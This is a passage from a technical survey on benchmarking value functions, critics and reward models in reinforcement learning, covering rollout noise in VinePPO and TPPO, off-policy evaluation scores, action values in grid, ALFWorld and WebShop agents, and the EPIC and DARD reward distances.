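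Mean absolute error against a few rollouts rewards overconfidence, so it can rank predictors wrongly when true values are close to 0 or 1. If a state's true value is 0.02, all 20 continuations fail about two times in three, giving a reference value of exactly 0. A predictor that outputs 0 has an expected error of 0.020, while one that outputs the true value has an expected error of 0.027. The problem is much worse with a single rollout. At a true value of 0.7, the correct prediction has an expected error of 0.42, while a prediction of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30.

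Averaging over many states removes most of the remaining noise. If the noise in each reference value is about 0.11, it shifts the average over 5,000 states by only about 0.002. The choice of problems adds more uncertainty, because there are only about 1,000 problems and states from the same problem resemble one another. Chen and colleagues report no confidence intervals for these scores. They also list Hista at 0.132 in one comparison and 0.142 in another, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same kind of problem, so a gap of 0.01 between separate runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

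The right number of rollouts depends on what the benchmark is for. With n rollouts, the worst-case standard error is 0.5/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

| Rollouts per state | Standard error at 0.5 | Perfect predictor's error at 0.5 | Continuations for 5,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.088 | 100,000 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 640,000 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 1,280,000 |
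| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 5,000,000 |

For ranking predictors by squared error on a fixed budget, adding states is usually better than adding rollouts per state. Extra rollouts only reduce noise in the reference values, while extra states also reduce the error from which states happen to be in the test. Judging a single state, or measuring how far a critic is from perfect, requires more rollouts per state. Measuring a change in value between two states requires even more. The difference between two estimates has √2 times the standard error of either one, so it takes about 200 rollouts from each state for a change of 0.1 to equal two standard errors.

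### VinePPO's tolerance test

An earlier evaluation, in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024), used far more rollouts per state. It ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step in a seven-billion-parameter model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the resulting average. The PPO critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to about 65%. The VinePPO method replaces the critic with the average of a few new rollouts from each step during training, nine by default. Its estimates were correct 70 to 90% of the time.

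Even 256 rollouts leave noticeable noise relative to a tolerance of 0.05. When the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.031, and the reference value falls within 0.05 of the truth about 88% of the time. A perfect predictor would therefore fail about 12% of the time. Raising its pass rate to 95% would take nearly 400 rollouts.

VinePPO's own estimates are more limited still, because the closest nine rollouts can come to 0.5 is 4/9 or 5/9, and both miss by 0.056. After allowing for noise in the reference value, VinePPO would be counted correct only about one time in five on states with a true value of 0.5. It could reach 70 to 90% overall only if most states had values close to 0 or 1, where nine rollouts nearly always agree. This fits Kazemnejad and colleagues' other finding that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success. The percentage of correct predictions therefore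 depends heavily on how many states have values close to 0 or 1.

In their other tests, the critic often gave high values to states from which the model almost always failed, and low values to states from which it almost always succeeded. The critic's error grew towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic's error grew because early steps resemble the training data and later ones are more varied. One reason VinePPO's error shrank is that outcomes become more certain towards the end, so nine rollouts vary less.

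They also sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the step with the highest reference value. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the critic stayed near that level for most of training. Some failures are unavoidable because many steps are almost equally good. If two steps both had a true value of 0.5, estimates from 256 rollouts each would typically differ by about 0.04, and which one ranked higher would be due to chance. But with the same reference values, VinePPO's estimates ranked the top step first far more often.

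These results came from a critic that looked healthy by a standard measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in true values that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can probably score that high by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two next steps in the same solution.

Rollouts are a practical replacement for a critic only when restoring states and generating text are fast enough. VinePPO increased the time per training step from 80 to 380 seconds for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and from 312 to 583 seconds for the larger one. It still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of PPO's total time on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger, because it needed fewer steps.

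### TPPO's test of direction

The October 2026 evaluation in *TPPO* tests whether a critic gets the direction of change right. Wang and colleagues used 64 problems, eight solutions per problem and nine points in each solution, from 10% to 90% of its length. They ran 128 continuations from each point at five stages of training for each of two methods, 5.9 million in total. The PPO critic's near-chance results in the FrozenLake section come from this test.

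With 128 rollouts, a small change between neighbouring points may be pure noise. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each change by its estimated standard error:

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{|\widehat V_{j+1}-\widehat V_j|}{\sqrt{s_j^2/n_j+s_{j+1}^2/n_{j+1}}} ,$$

where s is the standard deviation of the rewards at a point. They report accuracy once for all non-zero changes and once for changes larger than one standard error. At the last stage of PPO training, 49% of the 4,096 intervals had a non-zero change and 33% passed the stricter filter. In the other half the two estimates were identical, most likely because every continuation from both points had the same outcome.

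The stricter filter still lets through a lot of noise. If the true change is zero and the values are not extreme, chance produces a difference of more than one standard error about 32% of the time. If the true change is exactly one standard error, the difference between the reference values has the right sign only 84% of the time. Assuming critics' mistakes are independent of errors in the references, this noise pulls every score towards 50% without changing how critics rank. For example, against references that are right 84% of the time, a perfect critic would score 84%, and a critic that is right 60% of the time would score about 57%.

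That makes the small differences somewhat more meaningful than they look. With the policy held fixed, Wang and colleagues' cumulative critic reached 53.94% under the stricter filter, against 51.14% for a standard critic with the same loss. When each method trained its own policy, the cumulative critic led by 4.9 to 7.4 points over the last four checkpoints. The bootstrap intervals around these leads exclude zero, but the bootstrap resamples solutions and holds the 64 problems fixed, so the intervals don't measure how much the result would vary with other problems.

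The paper also compares the sign of the advantage, R − V, where R is the solution's final reward and V is the critic's prediction. The cumulative critic leads by 15.3 to 19.9 points on this measure, but this is much weaker evidence. R is either 0 or 1, so it alone determines the sign whenever V is strictly between them. A critic that always output 0.5 would score as well as an excellent one. The cumulative critic's output always lies in this range, whereas an ordinary PPO critic's can fall outside it.

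### Scoring the value of whole policies

Before language models, researchers faced similar questions when comparing policies without running them. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's average return from data that another policy collected. This is useful in healthcare or robotics, where trying out a bad policy could do harm. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a standard test for such estimates. It supplies recorded data and a set of policies, and compares each policy's estimated value with its true value. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the set includes snapshots from different stages of training, so that the policies vary in quality.

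The benchmark has three scores. Absolute error is the gap between the estimated and true value of a policy. Rank correlation measures how well the estimates put the policies in order. Regret@k is the return lost by considering only the k policies with the highest estimates:

$$\text{Regret@}k=\max_{i\in\text{all policies}}V_i-\max_{j\in\text{top }k\text{ by estimate}}V_j .$$

Suppose three policies have true values of 80, 70 and 20. One method estimates 50, 40 and −10, and another estimates 74, 76 and 20.

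| | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 40, −10 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| 74, 76, 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 10 |

The method with the larger errors picks the best policy, and the more accurate one does not. The first is more useful for choosing between policies, which depends on ranking them correctly, and the second is more useful for deciding whether any of them is safe to deploy, which requires accurate value estimates.

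Regret@k also ignores every policy in the top k except the best one. With k = 2, the second method's regret falls to zero, and it would stay at zero even if the other policy in the top two were disastrous. *SCOPE-RL* (2023), a software library for these evaluations, therefore also reports the worst policy among the top k and the spread of their values.

Averaging a critic's predictions at the starting states gives one number per policy, which lets the critic serve as an off-policy evaluator. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that this ranked policies well for two training methods that keep the policy close to the recorded data. With a critic retrained for evaluation, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks, but it was quite low for a third method, D4PG, on the hardest simulated movement tasks.

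A method that does well on a test of whole policies may still estimate values poorly partway through a task. The group average in SVEB would do well on such a test because it estimates the value at the start of each problem from 40 attempts, but its estimates at intermediate states are off by 0.164 on average. Conversely, a critic could track every rise and fall in value within a solution but overestimate every value by the same amount.

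The three scores remain in use, for example in *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025). Other work has questioned how well results from one set of tests carry over to new conditions. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, varied their experiments to stress-test the methods. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the evaluation methods have settings of their own, and that choosing them well typically requires information from outside the recorded data. That information is available in a simulator but may not be in a hospital, where a method could then do worse than its benchmark scores suggest.

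## Action values in a grid, a simulated home and a web shop

An agent partway through a task has to compare its possible next moves, so benchmarks for agents often test action values. A benchmark can measure a move's value by assuming ideal play afterward, or by letting a particular agent continue and recording how well it does. In a maze, a short program can find the best route. No known program shops perfectly, so in a web shop researchers run the agent many times after the move and average its scores.

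*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a maze and a web shop to test whether the hidden states of language-model agents that choose badly still contain the information needed to choose well.

### The grid: shortest path on the map so far

The maze is a 5 by 5 grid with obstacles. The agent sees only the four cells next to it, but its prompt lists every cell it has seen so far. It succeeds if it reaches the goal within 24 moves. The reference value of a move is minus the number of moves that would remain after it:

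$$V(s,a) = -\,d_{M}(s_a, g).$$

Here s_a is the cell the move leads to, g is the goal, and d_M is the length of the shortest path on M, the map of what the agent has seen. Cells the agent has not seen count as free.

In one recorded attempt, the agent is in column 1, row 1 of a grid whose columns and rows are numbered 0 to 4. The goal is in column 1, row 4, and the agent has just learned that the cell directly above it is blocked. The table compares the path lengths with Luo and colleagues' baseline, Manhattan distance, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows between two cells.

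| Move | Moves left on the known map | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Up | blocked | 2 |
| Left | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 4 | 4 |
| Down | 6 | 4 |

Manhattan distance ignores obstacles, so it ranks the blocked move first and cannot tell that going down wastes two moves.

The path lengths are exact for the known map but may be too short for the real one, because they count unseen cells as free. If the cell in column 2, row 2 also turns out to be an obstacle, the agent will need six more moves after going right. The reference value stays at −4 because it is based on what the agent knew when it made the decision. However, it is not based on the expected number of moves, which would account for the chance that some unseen cells are blocked. The prompt also includes a warning that an unknown cell "does not mean free". An agent that takes a longer route through confirmed cells is therefore being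 reasonably cautious, but the benchmark marks its choice as wrong.

A shortest-path value also needs a rule for states with no path to the goal. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in Sokoban by how much the shortest solution has shrunk, and gives unsolvable positions a score of zero.

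### The web shop: the average of 40 continuations

For WebShop, Luo and colleagues estimate the value of clicking on a product by running the model 40 times from just after the click and averaging the final scores. This continuation value depends on the agent's skill.

Suppose a search returns two products. Product A meets every requirement, for a score of 1, but the agent must choose a colour and a size on its page. Product B has no options to choose and meets three of four requirements, for a score of 0.75. The agent often runs out of steps while choosing A's options, so it buys A in 24 of 40 continuations, compared with 36 of 40 for B. Continuations without a purchase score 0. The estimates are 0.60 for A and 0.675 for B, so the reference ranks the worse product higher.

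With ideal play, both clicks would instead be worth 1 as long as enough steps remained, because a shopper who opened B by mistake would go back and buy A. Most of the differences that the benchmark measures in WebShop exist only because the agent is imperfect.

The estimates are also noisy. The scores for A have a variance of 0.24 and those for B a variance of 0.051, so the standard error of the difference is

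$$\sqrt{\frac{0.24}{40}+\frac{0.051}{40}} \approx 0.085.$$

The two averages differ by only 0.075. If they were the true values, a new set of 40 continuations for each product would put the products in the wrong order about one time in five. Luo and colleagues keep any pair of products whose averages differ, however slightly, so some of their labels are probably reversed.

### Right in the hidden state, wrong in the choice

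The study tests three models without training them on the tasks: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, and GPT-OSS-20B. It uses 1,400 grid maps and 1,502 shopping tasks. The models reached the goal on 12.6%, 58.1% and 54.6% of the grid maps, respectively, and the smallest model went back and forth between the same actions in 81.2% of its attempts. In WebShop the smallest model did best, with an average score of 0.51 against 0.29 and 0.25, mainly because the other two often failed to buy anything.

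Luo and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' hidden states. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, with weights fitted to predict some quantity. In the grid, the probe uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict the values of all four moves. In WebShop, it uses the hidden states at two product codes in the prompt to predict which product has the higher continuation value. Both probes use hidden states from before the model has written anything. The WebShop baseline uses TF-IDF to measure word overlap between the shopping instruction and each product, giving rare words more weight.

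The probes ranked moves correctly even where an obstacle forced a detour and Manhattan distance gave the wrong order. In WebShop, word overlap was a strong baseline because much of the task is matching words. The table shows how often the model's own choice and the probe's choice each matched the reference, as a percentage of the decisions tested.

| | Policy right | Probe right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right |
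|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 41.4 | 97.9 | 58.3 | 1.8 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3 | 99.7 | 37.5 | 0.1 |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.2 | 98.2 | 34.2 | 0.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 48.7 | 84.3 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 55.2 | 82.3 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 49.9 | 80.2 | 39.8 | 9.5 |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. Reversed labels are unlikely to explain it, because they pull the scores of both the probe and the policy towards 50%. The probe may therefore be more accurate than its score suggests, while a policy that scores about 50% on choices between two products does no better than chance. However, the model was already undecided on these shopping decisions. The researchers sampled 48 actions at each page and kept the page only if the model sometimes chose a different product from its usual one.

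The probe's success shows that a simple formula can extract the ranking from the hidden state, but not that the model computes the values or uses them to choose an action. The probe was trained on many correct answers and the model had none, so the comparison partly reflects that training. In the grid, the prompt also contains the position, the goal and the whole known map. A network can carry this information in a form that a probe can turn into path lengths, without comparing the moves. A useful control would be a probe trained with the same labels on a network with random weights, because the study's baselines are fixed rules that are not fitted to the labels.

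Changing the hidden state gives more direct evidence about what the model uses. When Luo and colleagues pushed the hidden state in the direction that the probe reads as "higher value", the model's preferences changed little or inconsistently. They had more success with a direction learned from how the hidden state changes naturally, for example between two grid prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. Pushing along this second direction, towards whichever action the probe favoured, raised the small model's success from 14% to 30% on 100 test maps and the large model's average shopping score from 0.36 to 0.45. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on only six more maps, which could be chance. The grid controller also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the probe's top choice, so the changes to the hidden state may not account for the whole gain.

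### Step values in a simulated home

In ALFWorld, the household simulator, ideal play is hard to define because the agent does not know where things are. Counting unseen cells as free gives sensible routes in a maze, but assuming that every closed cupboard contains the mug would make all cupboards equally good. ALFWorld comes with a hand-coded expert that searches the places where each type of object usually is. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) ran this expert for up to 60 steps per game. It solved 122 of 134 games in unfamiliar rooms and 116 of 140 in familiar ones, so it is a standard of competent but not optimal play.

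Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, estimates values for the current agent instead, without returning to any state. The method, AgentPRM, runs the agent many times on each task and stores every attempt in a table indexed by state and action. The value of an action is the average return of the attempts that passed through that entry:

$$\widehat{Q}(s,a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{G}(s,a)}G(\tau),$$

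where 𝒢(s,a) is the set of those attempts and G(τ) is the discounted return from that point on. If three attempts take the mug from the same shelf after the same history and two of them succeed, taking the mug is worth about 0.67 before discounting. The state includes the full history of observations and actions, so exact repeats become rare as attempts diverge, and many of these averages rest on a single attempt. A process reward model then learns to predict them.

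Choudhury checks the reward model by its effect on task success. Three rounds of training raised a three-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. In a further test, best-of-N, the agent writes 16 candidate responses at each turn and carries out the one that the reward model scores highest. Using the first reward model, which had learned the original agent's values, this added 3.0 percentage points to that agent's success rate and 10.4 to the next agent's. The gain from best-of-N therefore depends on the agent as well as the reward model, and is a poor guide to how accurate the values are.

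A learned score can also keep rising while the agent gets worse. In one run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps while the reward model's average score continued to climb. Choudhury tried to detect the problem by training several reward models on different parts of the data, but all of their scores rose together.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) also called their method *AgentPRM*, but tested it on WebShop, a grid world called BabyAI and a crafting game called TextCraft, not on ALFWorld. The training target for each step is the reward model's own prediction for the step before it, plus a weighted sum of the later changes in prediction, in which more distant changes count for less. The target for the last step is the actual outcome. This temporal-difference estimate has less random variation than a single outcome, but any error in the predictions passes into the targets. The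 method also trains the model to predict changes between steps correctly, to capture progress as well as the chance of success.

Xi and colleagues compare this temporal-difference method with labels from 16 rollouts per step. On WebShop, the temporal-difference version succeeded on 74% of tasks against 72% when choosing the best of 64 attempts, and on 76% against 70.5% in a step-by-step search. It also used about half as many tokens to make the labels. The test has only 100 tasks, so the smaller gap is a difference of two tasks. The rollout labels were also crude, because a step received a value of 1 if any of its 16 rollouts succeeded and 0 otherwise. A step with a true value of 0.1 would receive a label of 1 about 81% of the time. Averaging the same 16 outcomes would have made a fairer comparison.

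Neither AgentPRM paper compares its step values with separately measured ones. An easy partial check is possible in ALFWorld, where some moves are clearly useful or useless. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses rules to pick out steps that advance the task, such as heating the required object, and steps that waste a move, such as revisiting a place before finding the object. The critics in one PPO baseline gave useful steps an average advantage 0.41 standard deviations higher than wasted ones. If the advantages followed a normal distribution, a random useful step would score above a random wasted one only about 61% of the time. The rules leave out steps that fit neither description, including most of the search for an object.

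### Sharing continuations between attempts

Many training methods estimate the value of an action from the single attempt in which it occurred, so a good action followed by a mistake gets a low estimate. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this problem with a method they call ConCal. It finds points in different attempts at the same task where the agent took the same action in the same observed state and arrived at the same next state. It then moves each attempt's estimate towards the group average, which gets a weight of n/(n + 1) in a group of n attempts.

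Suppose three attempts share such a step, success is worth 10, and their own estimates are 10, 0 and 0. The average is 3.3 and its weight is 0.75, so the new estimates are 5, 2.5 and 2.5. ConCal passes these values back to earlier steps in each attempt and repeats the calculation. In one shopping task, the agent had chosen the right colour and still needed to choose a size. The attempt in which it chose the size eventually failed, while an attempt in which it clicked the colour again succeeded. The single-attempt estimate was 7.0 higher for the pointless click than for choosing the size, while ConCal's estimate was 0.6 higher for choosing the size.

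To test accuracy, the researchers split the eight attempts at each task into two sets of four. They estimated action values from one set, used the returns in the other as the reference, and then swapped the sets.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of actions compared | 405 | 137 |
| Correct order, single attempts | 58.8% | 74.5% |
| Correct order, ConCal | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Reduction in squared error | 34.3% | 16.8% |

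ConCal's values are closer to the reference mainly because they are less extreme. When the researchers shrank the gaps between the single-attempt estimates to match ConCal's, without changing their order, they obtained most of the same reduction in squared error. ConCal also orders the values better, but the gain is about ten pairs in each environment.

Each action's reference value is also based on at most three returns, and sometimes only one, because each comparison needs at least two different actions among four attempts. If two actions lead to success 70% and 40% of the time and each has one reference attempt, a perfect ranking would agree with the reference in only 78% of the cases where the outcomes differ.

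ConCal also treats two states as the same when their observations and the preceding step match, even if the agents have different histories or different numbers of steps left. An agent with two steps left could therefore be given the same value as one with twenty, and that value could be wrong for both.

### Returning to the same state

Repeated rollouts avoid this matching problem if the researcher can restore the state exactly. Ye and colleagues save and reload complete states in Sokoban and Minesweeper. For ALFWorld, they reset the game and replay all the commands, because its engine offers no general way to save a state. According to *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, the game keeps its state inside a C library, so a Python program cannot copy it directly. Replaying needs no new text from the model, but it takes longer for states later in the game. Running 40 continuations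 from the 25th step would require replaying 1,000 commands in total.

In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) restore two states per attempt during training in ALFWorld, WebShop and a science simulator, and run four continuations from each. Even this small number required 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the method they built on, though only 1.25 times as much time. For a state with an even chance of success, a success rate estimated from four continuations has a standard error of 0.25. The continuations therefore serve as training data for a value function, which can average out some of the noise across many states.

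The agent's context is part of the state too. A language model chooses its next action from the text in its prompt, so the same kitchen state can have different values after different histories. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the environment and the agent's context together, and takes the earlier model outputs from a log instead of regenerating them.

In a random environment, a benchmark that estimates values by restoring a state needs to draw new random numbers for each continuation. When *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) restores a simulated robot or an Atari game, it also restores the random-number generator, so each branch resumes the same sequence of chance events. The restoration is faithful, but reusing the sequence would spoil a value estimate. For example, the true value of the FrozenLake cell between two holes is 0.53. If 40 continuations of the best policy all resumed the same random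 sequence, every one would slip in the same way, and the estimate would be exactly 0 or 1.

On a live website, replaying a click on "buy" places a second order, and a page may respond differently an hour later. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, therefore returns to a saved state instead of replaying actions. This works only because the agent runs in a sandbox where its actions cannot change outside systems. *Planarian* saves only what has changed in a sandbox, which reduced snapshot overhead to about a tenth of that for full copies in tests on system-administration tasks.

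### Actions nobody can list and values that expire

A grid has four moves, and ALFWorld gives the agent a list of permitted commands. A WebShop search can be any text, so Luo and colleagues leave out searches and test only clicks on products. This omits a decision that determines which products the agent can choose from. Their sampling also limits the test to clicks the model is already likely to make. If the best product on the page is not among the 48 samples, the benchmark cannot detect that the model missed it.

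As in SVEB, continuation values go out of date when the policy changes. Choudhury keeps each new agent close to the one whose attempts trained the reward model, because the predictions become less reliable as the two diverge, and then collects new attempts for the next round. In Luo and colleagues' experiment on changing hidden states, the intervention altered 55.1% of the large model's tested decisions in WebShop, so the continuation values measured earlier no longer described the steered agent. The grid values remained valid because they are distances.

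## EPIC: measuring the distance between two reward functions

A benchmark can check a predicted value by subtracting it from a reference value, but this does not work for reward functions, because two of them can assign different rewards to every step and still have the same optimal policy. A useful distance between reward functions must be unaffected by such differences and still reflect those that would change an agent's behaviour.

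### Two rewards with the same best policy

Suppose an agent moves among three states in a row, A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring state, and the task never ends. Under the original reward, every step that ends in C earns 1 and every other step earns 0. The best policy is to walk to C and stay there. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this policy gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from B.

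A second reward function doubles the original and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step from s to s′, where Φ is 20 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C. The resulting rewards are:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −11 | −18 |
| B | 8 | −1 | −8 |
| C | 18 | 9 | 2 |

The agent cannot jump between A and C, but the reward function gives those jumps a number anyway, which matters later.

The best policy is the same under the second reward, even though moving from B to C now gives −8 and moving from B back to A gives 8. Each further step in C gives 2, and each further step in A gives −2. Going from B to C and staying there therefore returns −8 + 18 = 10, while going to A and staying there returns 8 − 18 = −10.

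The added term is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, and Φ is the potential. Developers use shaping to give an agent more frequent feedback. It leaves the best policy alone because the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel along a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The first term on the right vanishes as T grows, so shaping lowers every return from a given starting state by the same amount and does not change the order of policies. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the order either. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added term changes the best policies for some reward and some environment.

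### Computing the distance

The average absolute difference between the two rewards over all nine steps is 8.7. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that is zero for such a pair.

The first step puts each reward function into a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m .$$

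Here m(x) is the average reward for leaving state x when the action and next state are drawn at random from chosen distributions of actions and states, and m̄ is the average of m(x) over the same distribution of states. If a potential raises the reward of every step out of s, it raises m(s) by the same amount, so subtracting m(s) removes the effect. The last term removes any constant.

In the example, with the three states equally likely, the second reward averages −10.33 for steps out of A, −0.33 for steps out of B and 9.67 for steps out of C. The average over all steps is −0.33. The canonical reward for moving from B to C is therefore

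$$-8 + 0.9(9.67) + 0.33 + 0.9(0.33) = 1.33.$$

The same calculation gives 1.33 for every step that ends in C and −0.67 for every other step. The canonical values for the original reward are 0.67 and −0.33, so the two canonical rewards differ only by a factor of two.

The second step removes scale by taking the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution, a chosen set of steps with a weight for each. The distance is

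$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}} .$$

The EPIC distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the example, the correlation ρ is 1, so the distance is 0.

Comparing the two raw rewards without first putting them in canonical form would give the wrong answer. Their correlation is −0.52, which gives a distance of 0.87. A reward function that gives 1 for each step ending in B, which really would teach an agent the wrong behavior, is also 0.87 from the original.

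In larger environments, EPIC estimates the averages from samples. Gleave and colleagues computed 25 distances for a simple simulated task in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. Training policies on the same rewards would have taken more than four hours.

### What the distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric, satisfies the triangle inequality, and can be zero for two rewards that are not identical. They also proved that shaping or positively rescaling either reward leaves the distance unchanged.

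The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query, for example because a person has to provide each answer. A benchmark's builders can fit a proxy reward once and establish that its EPIC distance from the true reward is at most ε. Any learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the proxy plus ε.

Their main theorem concerns regret, the return lost under the true reward R_A by an agent that follows the best policy for another reward R_B:

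$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

K is large, and the guarantee is weak, if the two best policies often take a step that is rare in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any dynamics (the rules that determine the next state), provided the coverage condition is met.

The bound can be very loose. With all nine steps equally likely in the three-state example, K is 9 and the right-hand side is more than 800 times the distance. No policy in that example can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.01. In practice, a measured distance of 0.1 or 0.3 is useful for comparing reward functions but guarantees little by itself.

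EPIC distance gives no matching lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues show that no distance could give one for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so regret is always zero however different the rewards are.

A large EPIC distance can still be a useful warning that two rewards may lead to different behavior in other environments. The EPIC paper gives two rewards for a 3 by 3 grid that have the same best policy if every move succeeds, but are 0.27 apart. When the agent can slip, the best policy for one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a cell with a penalty of 4. A test that trained agents only on the version without slipping could have found no difference.

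### Does it predict how well a trained agent does?

Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to travel round a wall to a goal. They learned four rewards, two of them with AIRL, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations, and designed a fifth, Mirage, to make the EPIC distance misleading. They then trained new agents on each reward and measured their return under the true reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. For the coverage distribution, they used random actions, an expert, or a mixture that switched between the two.

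| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
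| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, the distance separates the two good ones from the two bad ones in both mazes. It is less informative within the good pair. The preference reward is about twice as far from the truth as the regression reward on random data, yet its agents did better in the changed maze. Four learned rewards are also few from which to judge a correlation, although the distance and the regret also moved together while each reward was being learned. (The section on retraining returns to this with a 10 by 10 grid in which the EPIC distance rose during reward learning.)

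The AIRL rows show why a successful agent is weak evidence that its reward is correct. AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards did far worse. The rewards were probably reasonable on the steps the first policies took and wrong elsewhere.

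Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so on their data Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Yet an agent trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. A policy that mixes random and expert actions gets around the wall and then strays from the goal, so it reaches the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.397.

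Gleave and colleagues reply that any method that only queries a reward function, including training an agent on it, can detect errors only on the steps it tests. They recommend testing a broad range of plausible steps. This is difficult because the builder of a benchmark has to guess in advance where a learned reward might be wrong, whereas Gleave and colleagues knew where the mirage was.

### Steps that cannot happen

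The canonical form samples the next state independently of the current one, so computing it requires rewards for transitions that the environment does not allow. A learned reward function has not been trained on such transitions, so the rewards it gives them may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room.

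The effect can be large even with three states. Changing the original reward only for the impossible jump from A to C, from 1 to −5, leaves every policy's return unchanged. Yet the EPIC distance between the two versions is 0.56, even if the correlation covers only the seven possible steps, because the averages in the canonical form still include the jump.

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. It keeps the correlation but changes the averages:

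$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s) - \gamma\,n(s,s') .$$

Here h(x) is the average reward over the steps the agent could take from x, according to a simulator or a learned model of the environment. The term n(s, s′) is the average over steps from a state reachable from s to a state reachable from s′. Shaping still cancels. Some of the steps in n(s, s′) may be impossible, but the states they connect are at least close together.

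The table compares the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to avoid moving obstacles, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. It gives both distances between each learned reward and the true reward, measured on data from random actions, and the return of agents trained on each learned reward. Returns are comparable only within one environment.

| Environment and reward | EPIC | DARD | Return |
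|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls, regression including impossible steps | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 |
| Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, regression including impossible steps | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

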